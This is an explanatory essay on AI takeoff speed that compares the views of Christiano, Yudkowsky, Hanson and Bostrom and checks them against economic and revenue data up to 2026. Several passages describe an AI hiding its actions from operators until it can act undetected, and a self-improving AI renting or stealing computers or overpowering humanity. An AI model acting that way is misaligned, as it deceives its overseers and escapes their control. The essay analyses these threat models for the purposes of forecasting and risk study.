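# Takeoff speed and how capability gains are spread across successive generations of AI systems

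## What takeoff speed is and what counts as a generation

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how fast that happens. Much of the argument about takeoff speed is over whether, when a much better AI system appears, the next-best thing is a person or a slightly weaker AI. If it is a person, nobody else has anything comparable, and whoever controls the new system could pull far ahead. But if it is a slightly weaker AI, other people may already be using something nearly as good, and the new system has to compete with it.

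In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky thought takeoff would take between a few hours and a few years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later argued for the gradualist view.

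### Generations, predecessors and decisive leads

A generation is a new AI system that replaces an earlier one as the best available, whether or not its developer releases it to the public. Its predecessor is the system that was the best available just before it arrived. Version numbers are a poor guide to either, because a company can sell several numbered versions of a product without any of them being the best in the world. When one laboratory overtakes another, the predecessor is the rival's system, which the rival still has.

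Almost any new system has some predecessor, but people disagree about how much weaker the predecessor is and who has been able to use it. If a company saves a copy of its model every day during training, each copy is slightly better than the last, and capability rises smoothly across the series. But if no rival ever had one of the earlier copies and no customer ever used one, people outside the company see only the final copy, and the relevant comparison for them is with whatever they were using before.

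The start and end of a takeoff are also hard to pin down. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated the start to when a machine reaches the intelligence of an individual human. He also marked two higher levels, where the system does most of the work of improving itself and where it matches the whole of human civilisation. AI Impacts, a research group, instead describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and warns that the criteria for whether this has happened are generally ambiguous. The two descriptions can give different dates, because a system that stays in a laboratory could pass Bostrom's baseline while having little influence on the world.

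A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could dominate all its rivals combined. Whether the holder would use it is, for Bostrom, a separate question. What counts as decisive also changes over time. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today.

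People disagree about how big a lead that takes. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader argued that a project need not outproduce the world, since outmatching its armies might be enough. Christiano replied that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times more productive, and that even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest fraction of the world's output. Another reader cited the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as a real case of a decisive lead, but someone objected that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry.

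### What "fast" and "slow" run together

People who call takeoff "fast" or "slow" usually mean several things at once. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasted a breakthrough within a small group ("fast") with a continuous, distributed acceleration ("slow"). That contrast is partly about speed and partly about who ends up with the gains, and it combines at least four questions.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability rises from human level to far beyond it, measured in calendar time. It is distinct from how soon the takeoff begins. Bostrom noted that one can expect a very long wait followed by a very quick rise.

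Progress in AI capability is continuous when it goes in small steps along a trend, and discontinuous when it includes a jump worth many years of the earlier trend. Whether progress looks continuous depends on what one measures. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about it. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The AI's IQ grows at the same rate in both years, but someone measuring its effects on society would see a jump.

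A jump in capability makes it more likely that the gains stay in one project, since some project has to reach it before the others do. Speed alone does not have the same effect. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an analysis from a project that models the arguments about AI risk, allows for an intelligence explosion in which every project accelerates evenly and none gets a chance to pull ahead. It also allows for smooth progress in which only a few projects can compete, because building such systems costs so much up front.

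Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Yudkowsky has doubted that output would rise noticeably before a takeoff, partly because regulators can keep a working technology, such as the self-driving car, out of use for years. If he is right, AI could become far more capable while economic growth looks normal.

A continuous takeoff can also be fast. Suppose AI climbs from human level to far beyond it in one year, with a slightly better system every week. A legislature might pass one budget in that time. The same climb could happen whether one company or twenty built those systems, and whether or not most businesses had begun to use them by the end of the year.

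People in the debate hold mixed positions. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about whether a jump will come with it and whether many comparably powerful systems will exist afterwards. Hanson expects no explosion and no jump, but he still expects the economy to double every few weeks or months, which is far faster than most people would guess from the word "gradualist".

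### Good's argument and Bostrom's relation

The idea of takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, on principles he declined to guess at.

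The argument involves generations from the start, since each machine designs the next. But in his much-quoted paragraph he gives no figure for how long a generation takes or how much better each machine is than the one before. He also moves from "could design a better machine" to an explosion without asking whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the difficulty rises quickly enough, progress can slow down even if every machine designs a better successor.

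Bostrom put that missing term into a simple relation:

Rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Bostrom called effort "optimization power" and defined it as design work weighted by its quality. He called resistance "recalcitrance" and defined it as how hard it is to make the system smarter with a given amount of that work. Resistance can rise or fall as the system improves. He compared this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain. A takeoff can be fast because resistance is low, or because effort grows faster than resistance does.

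He expected effort to grow in two phases. Once a system reaches human level, people add money and researchers because it looks promising, but most of the work still comes from outside the system. Then, at what he called the crossover, the system begins to supply most of the effort, so each gain in its ability also increases the effort that goes into the next one.

In Bostrom's illustrative example, steady outside effort has been doubling a system's ability every 18 months, and the system's own contribution comes to equal that effort at the crossover. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and ability rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the outside effort was steady. If constant effort produced regular doublings, resistance must have been falling, and the example assumes that it keeps falling. If the effort had instead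 been growing, the same record would imply a smaller fall in resistance, or none, and later growth would be slower. With constant resistance and the system doing all the work, his relation gives ordinary exponential growth. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* stresses that Bostrom offered these equations only as illustrations and knew that treating intelligence as a single number was a simplification.

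He sorted takeoffs into three bands by how long they last:

| Band | Duration | What people could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try policies in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond with institutions and systems that already exist |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they had prepared in advance |

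Bostrom thought the slow band improbable but did not rule it out. Later writers use the same words differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also from Astral Codex Ten, describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. People had been calling that sort of forecast "slow takeoff", but in Bostrom's table it is moderate. The essay compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual from one millimetre to the next but still very steep.

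Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff drew early criticism from people who took the subject seriously. In *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter, Grace (2014) laid out the argument in ten steps and said she did not think it held. The step she found most controversial was that quick progress before the crossover would either be explosive in itself or mean that the crossover was close. Bostrom had also suggested that a new human-level machine might improve abruptly by reading the internet. A commenter on the guide asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of it before reaching human level. Language models did take in huge amounts of web text while still well short of human ability in most things. That source of sudden improvement therefore looks much weaker now than it did in 2014, although it was only one of several on Bostrom's list.

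### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. It becomes an intelligence explosion when the loop is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating without added outside inputs. Weak loops are ordinary, and Grace used Google as an example. Suppose its engineers make finding things online 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvements arrive about 1.0005 times as fast, a real effect but far too small to notice. For the loop to dominate, AI has to do a large part of the work that goes into making AI, and people can try to measure that share. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call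 the degree to which AI is accelerating AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities.

Bostrom remarked that a system might improve itself or design a successor, and that the two were equivalent for his purposes. They are equivalent for the speed of capability gains but not for who shares in them, because a system that designs a successor still exists afterward, and other people may have access to it. Grace made the related point in the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* that if most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, then the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar pace.

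### Lead time and capability gap

Two measures of being ahead are easy to confuse. Lead time is how many months of calendar time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's at one moment. Take a follower six months behind:

- If capability doubles every twelve months, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable.
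- If capability doubles every two months, the leader's system is 8 times as capable.

The lead time is the same in both lines. "Times as capable" also requires a scale on which doubling means something, and there is no such agreed scale for intelligence in general.

Bostrom used lead time to make a first estimate of whether one project would pull far ahead of the others. In six technology races between the twentieth-century superpowers, he put the gap between the leader and the nearest follower at very roughly one to 60 months. A takeoff lasting days would be over before a follower even one month behind had begun its own, while one lasting decades would leave time for several projects to advance together. For moderate takeoffs, such as Davidson's three years, the comparison does not settle whether one project would pull ahead, and most of the present disagreement is about takeoffs of that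 length.

Christiano expects the gains to be spread across successive systems, because somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful system before anyone builds the system itself. Yudkowsky thinks one system can jump far ahead of everything before it, just as no slightly worse bomb preceded the first nuclear bomb. Others accept smooth progress but still expect a winner, because a lead of a few months can become decisive once everything moves faster. Critics such as the writer Kevin Kelly, whose objection Grace reports, expect slower processes to hold every generation back even as thinking gets faster.

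## The view that weaker predecessors spread the gains

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff starts from the observation that, in engineering, people usually build a worse version of something before a good one. In his 2018 essay, he applied this to AI and concluded that the first extremely powerful system would arrive in a world that slightly less powerful systems had already changed.

### Christiano's argument step by step

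The notes in brackets mark which steps are empirical, meaning that evidence could show them to be false.

1. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build than the very powerful version. (Empirical, though few people doubt it. The open question is how much easier.)
2. Many people with money are trying to build the most useful AI they can. (Empirical.)
3. Somebody therefore builds the slightly worse version first. (Follows from the claims above.)
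4. The slightly worse version is nearly as useful, so it brings growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. (Empirical, and the most disputed.)
5. The world has therefore already changed a great deal when the full version arrives. (Follows, if people have had time to put the weaker version to use.)

The condition about time matters a great deal, because if the weaker AI came only a few hours before the stronger one, everything else on the list could be true and the world would still be unprepared. Christiano expected AI that could push world growth to perhaps 50% a year to come before AI that could push it to 100%, and he thought the gap would probably be years, rather than months or decades. In a written exchange about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky grants that some precursor will exist but doubts that it will come early enough, or do enough, to matter.

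Christiano expects the weaker version well in advance partly for financial reasons. If a company can raise a certain sum to train a system that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half that sum and train a system that could merely transform the world, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. For the stronger system to appear without a weaker predecessor, every investor would have to miss that opportunity. But this argument assumes that capability rises fairly evenly with spending. If half the money buys a system that can do almost nothing anyone will pay for, there are no profits to collect, so nobody builds it.

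Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two have similar brains, yet chimpanzees have no science or industry. If the last AI before the powerful one were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless and takeoff would be fast. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, while AI developers constantly select for usefulness. If generality is what makes a system useful, developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early. The first general AI systems would then be weaker than people overall, and would improve later.

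Christiano answered several other objections by pointing to intermediate systems. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Similarly, current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so some AI in between will take an intermediate length of time. The existence of intermediate systems is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how long they will remain the best available, and they won't spread the gains if that period is only a few hours. To argue for a longer period, Christiano relies on the record of other technologies, which he thinks strongly supports his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also doubts that AI is waiting for a single missing insight, because past AI applications depended relatively little on such insights.

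### Why "slow" means more impact, sooner

A slow takeoff, in Christiano's sense, means that AI has large effects earlier than it would in a fast one, though the word "slow" suggests that people have longer before AI matters. Suppose superintelligent AI arrives in 2040. If takeoff is fast, 2038 looks much like today, with some useful products and normal growth. If takeoff is slow, weaker systems have already remade industries and armies by 2038.

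Yudkowsky objected to holding the date of superintelligence fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so they expect the big effects to be further from today. Both men have a point, since Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence and Yudkowsky was counting forward from the present.

Christiano cared about the distinction because it changes what people should plan for. In a slow takeoff, the most dangerous systems become possible only after it is obvious that AI will transform the world, so researchers and policymakers get some time to try things out. But he thought they would get only a few years, with everything else changing quickly, and could easily fail without preparation.

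### The output test

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces, doubles over a complete four years before it first doubles within one. The four years must end before the one year begins, because any year in which output doubles is part of a longer period in which it also doubles, and the test would otherwise exclude almost nothing. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate. Christiano expected the same pattern at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

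A reply in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post, gives a simple model of what passing the test would look like. Suppose AI can do any work that people can do, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that AI output triples every year. With human output held level, the five years up to and including the first one-year doubling go like this:

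| Year | AI output at start of year (as % of human output) | AI output at end of year (as % of human output) | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 11% | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 300% | 100% |

Total output grows by a factor of 1.98 over the first four years, and a little growth in human output takes it past two, so this takeoff barely counts as slow by Christiano's test. In the first year, AI adds about as much to growth as a good year for trade might, and economists could argue over whether it had any effect. In the fourth year, the economy grows by 50%.

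The result changes if AI output grows faster. If it rises tenfold every year, total output doubles in the year that begins when AI produces an eighth as much as people do. Over the four years before that, AI would have added about 13% to total output. Even with ordinary growth on top, that is far short of a doubling, so the takeoff fails the test and counts as fast. In this model, the dividing line is where AI output roughly triples each year.

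World output may have come close to failing a similar test before. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo reviewed estimates of past output for AI Impacts and considered a possible case starting in the year 1300. Output doubled in the next 300 years but had not doubled over the previous 1,200. He decided that the case did not strictly count, because output had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year period. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was probably recovery.

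Output is also a flawed measure of AI, because economists have to value it against some basket of goods. Say the basket costs $100, and AI makes half the goods in it ten times cheaper without changing the price of the rest. The basket now costs $55, so the same income buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper instead, the same income buys about 2.0 times as much. The AI in the second case is a thousand times better at producing those goods, but measured output is only about 10% higher.

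### Hanson's different route

Hanson made a similar forecast for a different reason. In the 2008 debate he argued that innovation comes mostly from many small improvements, made in many places, which firms can trade with one another, and that no single project produces more than a small share of them. A firm that relied only on its own improvements would fall behind firms that bought everyone else's, so growth happens across the economy. For example, a company with an excellent AI for designing chips would still need other companies' factories, materials and software. It would have to sell its designs to pay for them, so its suppliers and customers would get part of the benefit.

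Christiano's argument would work even if advanced AI were a single program with no separate parts to trade, as long as somebody had built a slightly worse program earlier. He has said that he disagrees with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as the claim that AI will be messy and have lots of parts, and that these claims distract from the strongest part of the argument. Hanson also doubts that human-level AI will be a distinct product that someone invents at a particular time and place, whereas Christiano's argument allows for such a product if it had close predecessors.

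Some evidence counts against Hanson's view but not against Christiano's. A handful of general-purpose models now write software, translate, answer customers and solve mathematics problems. Hanson's view implies that many suppliers would offer many specialised tools for this work. In 2021, Yudkowsky claimed that events had already gone further against Hanson than Yudkowsky himself had expected. His claim seems fair as applied to how AI systems are built, but it is weaker as applied to trade, since the developers of these models buy chips from other companies and sell access to almost anyone.

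### The forecast against 2026

World output shows no sign yet of either kind of takeoff. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) reports that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world growth at 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At 3.1% a year, output would take about 23 years to double.

AI is already part of the reason growth is that high. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping growth near 3%. According to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), this investment is offsetting an energy shock from the war in the Middle East. But building data centres adds to output as any construction boom does, even if the AI inside them turns out to be useless. According to a Chinese business news report, Hou Xintong's *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*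 (2026), the IMF classes the effect as a boost to demand and says it remains to be seen whether higher productivity will follow. Christiano's forecast is about AI doing productive work, so the investment boom is only indirect evidence for it.

The same IMF forecast gives mixed evidence on Hanson's view. It raises projected growth for countries that supply AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, which fits his expectation that gains would spread through trade. But Khaleej Times also reports that 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The IMF notes a growing divide between countries that benefit from AI and those it has bypassed, although the war has also hit some economies much harder than others.

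AI company revenue is more informative than world output at this stage because it measures what customers will pay for the weaker systems that come before very powerful ones. Christiano later proposed using revenue to update the odds between slow and fast takeoff. On the slow view, general AI systems should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they should earn less, and he guessed at anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. He expected revenue of around $1 billion in 2023, which would rule out the lowest two steps and shift the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. Revenue of $100 billion would rule out four steps, for a total shift of a factor of 3.

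Revenue has since reached roughly that level. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), a forum post, puts OpenAI's revenue growth in 2025 at 200–300% and Anthropic's at around 800%. Anthropic's revenue then tripled in a single quarter of 2026 and by early May was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year. A participant in a 2026 online discussion estimated AI companies' revenue at about 0.4% of US output, or a little over $100 billion.

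This probably should not shift the odds by as much as a factor of 3. When Christiano made the proposal, a critic replied that he was scoring a prediction nobody had made. Someone can believe in a fast takeoff without having any view on what ordinary AI products will earn. It had also been clear for decades that software could take over part of the translation business, which alone is worth perhaps $60 billion a year. Christiano answered that a belief in fast takeoff has to include some limit on what weaker systems will do first, because without one those systems might transform the world, which would be a slow takeoff. He seems right that there must be a limit, but the critic is right that nobody sensible would have put it at a few billion dollars. The jump from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence than anything so far.

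Rapid revenue growth supports Christiano's claim that weaker systems are valuable, but it could also point to a fast takeoff under the output test. OpenAI's revenue at least tripled in 2025, and Anthropic's grew about ninefold. If revenue is a rough guide to AI output, both companies are growing at or above the rate at which the simple model switches from slow to fast. Few companies keep tripling their revenue for long, but if sales keep growing this quickly, output could double in one year without having doubled in the four years before. The comparison is loose because revenue leaves out the value customers get beyond the price they pay and includes sales taken from older software.

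### The argument over whether he was right

In 2025, people who had followed the original debate revisited it online, prompted by Yudkowsky's agreement that he had underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming as smart as a dull person to seeming as smart as Einstein. One participant reread part of Yudkowsky's 2021 exchange with Christiano and thought Christiano came out slightly better, because he had predicted more revenue and investment before human-level AI and smoother progress in coding.

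Christiano lost a bet to Yudkowsky on whether AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Christiano had said beforehand that such a result might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors were holding AI back more than the steady pace of scaling was.

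Others in the discussion thought it was too early to judge. World output had not doubled over four years or over one year, and AI had no discernible effect on it, so by Christiano's measure takeoff had not started. One of them added that if takeoff had started, it looked like the kind Christiano would call fast, because he had predicted that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening", and in 2025 most people's lives had changed little. Another participant replied that takeoff had begun under conditions nobody had modelled. Current systems are better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, so there was no clear moment when AI reached human level.

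By 2026 some observers had concluded that AI capability in the laboratories was running well ahead of its effect on the economy. They pointed to coding agents. Someone who saw one in 2021, and heard that any business could buy it at a reasonable price, would probably have expected it to change far more than it has, yet people still do most office work. If these observers are right, daily life will look normal to most people until it changes very suddenly, as Yudkowsky has long expected. One person with a similar view was willing to bet at two to one that the main predictions of Christiano's essay would fail. Those predictions are less likely to hold if superintelligence comes soon, because widely used weaker systems would then have less time to double the economy.

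Defenders of this view reply that most of the economic effects are still to come. AI revenue has been growing from a very small base, and businesses need time to reorganise around a new tool, during which output can fall at first. One defender conceded that Christiano had probably expected too much revenue before AI became able to overpower humanity. This defender still thought revenue would likely exceed $1 trillion a year by that point and could plausibly exceed $10 trillion. On a logarithmic scale, that is closer to Christiano's forecast than to Yudkowsky's.

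Economic data alone cannot settle how fast AI is improving. A commenter on the forum discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI* pointed out that small economic effects count only against a slow takeoff that has economic consequences. AI could still improve in small, regular steps while regulation and habit keep it out of most workplaces. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an extreme version of this, in which Yudkowsky seriously believes that an AI catastrophe could come before ordinary people can buy a self-driving car.

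The evidence up to 2026 fits some steps of Christiano's argument well. Weaker AI systems did come first, several companies built them, and customers pay large sums for them. The weakest part is his conclusion that the world will already have changed when the most powerful systems arrive, which depends on how quickly people adopt each generation compared with how quickly developers replace it. If a business takes three years to make full use of a model and a better one comes out every few months, most of the economy will be running on systems several generations old. Those users would struggle to compete with whoever has the newest system. A rival laboratory only one generation behind would be in a much better position, even if world output had hardly changed.

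## The view that one system jumps ahead of its predecessors

Yudkowsky agrees that every powerful AI will have a predecessor, but argues that the predecessor can contain nearly all of the same technology and still do almost none of the same things, in which case it is little use to rivals. He expects world output to stay close to trend until a single system can overpower everyone, and he expects that system to kill them. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the theory behind this view, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated it in writing.

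### Thresholds in usefulness

Christiano's argument depends on a slightly worse AI having nearly as much effect on the world as a slightly better one. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that this conflates how much of the technology a system contains, how well it thinks, and what it can accomplish.

A small change in technology can produce a large change in ability. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Very little of what went into it was new, yet he thought it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. A small change in ability can also make a large difference to what a system can be used for. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other methods.

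Yudkowsky also described a threshold that would exist even if ability rose smoothly. Suppose an AI would act against its operators if it could avoid detection, but it can hide only 95% of what it does. It would probably get caught, so it does nothing. A slightly better version, which might arrive two hours later, can hide everything, so it acts. The two systems have almost the same ability, but the first would have looked harmless to anyone watching it.

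Some of his other examples are weaker. He asked why no forerunner of Amazon, with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas, is now worth even a tenth as much. But much of Amazon's value comes from the customers and warehouses it built up over decades, so the comparison is better evidence of how markets reward a leader than of how much the last few ideas were worth.

Christiano replied that AlphaGo jumped ahead because few people had been trying. A single programmer could write one of the best Go programs until DeepMind put a large team on the problem. Even then, Christiano thought the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI before it became extremely powerful, which would leave few easy gains. But he said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

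Yudkowsky answered that heavy spending on a field does not mean that somebody is funding every promising path within it. The Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for a tiny share of what the world was spending on ways to travel. Similarly, someone could put $1 billion into the path that leads to powerful AI before anyone else had put in $100 million. He called such a path a "secret", a term he borrowed from the investor Peter Thiel. He conceded that powerful AI might instead come from a path that dozens of companies had already rushed into. Events since 2021 look more like this second case, with several rich companies building large language models in broadly similar ways, though somebody could still find a better path elsewhere.

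### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

Yudkowsky's other main argument is about AI that improves itself. He introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The key number, k, is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1.

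Fermi raised k by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then levelled off, until k reached 1.0006 and the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without them, at the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. A 0.6% change in k was the difference between a reaction that people could shut down without hurrying and one that could have killed them.

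For an AI, Yudkowsky uses k loosely to mean how much further improvement the system gets from reinvesting each improvement in itself. He describes three cases:

| Value of k | His name for it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fizzle | Each round of improvement yields less than the last, and progress stops |
| Slightly above 1 | Combustion | AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single system matters much |
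| Well above 1, with quick reinvestment | Explosion | One system rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people |

He attributes roughly the second case to Hanson and expects the third. How quickly the AI can reinvest its gains matters as much as their size. An investment that returns 0.1% every hour would compound to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. A self-improving AI would therefore rewrite its own software, or rent or steal computers, before waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

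Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI will either stall without human help or take off, and that few systems will stay between these two outcomes for long. He thought takeoff could begin before the AI was superhuman at everything. He guessed that the starting point was somewhere between a better version of an ordinary programming tool and a machine that could do computer science like many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann.

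Christiano expected intermediate systems here too. He thought AI would at some point double the speed of the whole field's research, then might double it again after another six months, and again after three. He asked why AI would need to double its ability every ten seconds before overtaking human researchers, since it would already pass them once it reached roughly their speed. He also argued that if one system could explode in a day, an earlier one could have exploded in a month and would have done so first. Yudkowsky answered that the tiny design change that moves k from 0.999 to 1.001 makes an enormous difference to the result.

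*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* objects that AI research doesn't lose discoveries the way a reactor loses neutrons. Any AI that can reliably improve itself will therefore make progress eventually, and the important question is how long each improvement takes. The essay also argues that an AI could do much of AI research before it can do all of it, just as interns can do most of a laboratory's work but still need a professor for the hardest problems.

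The reactor analogy also partly supports Christiano. A pile with k below 1 still multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If human researchers are the outside source, AI that approached the threshold in small steps would multiply their output many times before it could continue the research alone. The chain reaction would come without warning only if k jumped from well below 1 to above it, or if the small steps all came within a few days. Yudkowsky thinks something like this is likely, but he needs another argument to show it.

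Even in a very fast intelligence explosion, one project might get most of the gains or many might share them. Yudkowsky pointed out that the richest country does not pull endlessly further ahead of the others, because knowledge crosses borders, whereas early humans kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees, which could not acquire human genes. He thought AI projects would be more like the two species if there were few of them, they kept their methods secret and their programs were too different to exchange improvements. But he granted that shared code had sped up progress in chess programs, which made him take the opposite case more seriously. Leading AI developers now use similar enough methods that improvements could spread between them, although each keeps many details secret.

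### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky goes back to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees for evidence that jumps happen. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he told Christiano that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have but less than 10% of the effect on the environment.

He also used the fossil record to argue that intelligence did not become steeply harder to improve. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although he called this comparison heavily oversimplified. The brain's energy use supports the same conclusion. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had not been worth much, a mutation that let the brain do the same work with less energy should have led to smaller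 brains. Brains grew instead, so better ways of thinking must have made a larger brain more worthwhile. Evolution made these gains by blind trial and error, and researchers who could use each gain to find the next one ought to go much faster.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes what a similar pattern would look like in AI. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, and animals have been evolving for about 500 million years. The same fraction of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year. An AI at the level of a chimpanzee probably couldn't double the world's output, so going from that level to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. The essay describes its own comparison as very forced.

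An example from the same essay clarifies Christiano's reply that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology. A hypothetical company makes brilliant products but has never had a sales department. When it finally starts one, sales suddenly jump from almost nothing to millions. This can happen only because the managers had neglected something obviously profitable, and AI companies work hard to avoid that kind of neglect.

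Yudkowsky accepted that progress would look somewhat different when designers aim for general ability, but he thought the reply missed what evolution had shown to be possible. Natural selection can add only a modest number of genes in a few million years, and humans gained a huge range of abilities in that time. He concluded that some small change must turn a mind like a chimpanzee's into one that can learn nuclear physics, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers could find a similar change. He also complained that Christiano had assumed ability would grow smoothly with effort when people do the designing, without giving a specific account of how it should grow.

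Much of the human advantage may also have come from a gain that can happen only once. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and language lets humans build on what earlier generations learned. Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously in his 2013 paper but could not settle it. He suggested that humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold for sharing knowledge, since AI systems could copy themselves and pass on complete skills, but also that the first 1% might be worth more than all the rest. Language models are less likely to repeat this gain, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they can do any research of their own.

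The evolutionary record is good evidence that small design changes can have very large effects. It is much weaker evidence that AI developers would miss all the intermediate capabilities, since they test each version and sell whatever people will pay for.

### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a prediction they disagreed on. They began with Codex, then a new code-writing model from OpenAI. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful, and expected it to improve smoothly. He guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if most programmers were using it within two.

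AI coding tools now earn billions of dollars a year, so Christiano's figures were far too low. He underestimated the speed of growth, but that does not show that a jump occurred. The two considered betting on whether income from Codex would grow smoothly, but income was a poor measure of ability because programmers might be slow to adopt a sudden improvement, and competition could keep earnings well below the product's value to its users.

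Christiano also predicted that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI as competitors reduced its profit margins. The year before, he had moved most of his own Nvidia investment into other chip companies, whose shares then rose 50% while Nvidia's rose 70%. Nvidia has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world. This counts against Christiano's view, which relies on competition to close a lead, because Nvidia's lead lasted. Yudkowsky had declined to predict the opposite, so he gets little credit for the outcome.

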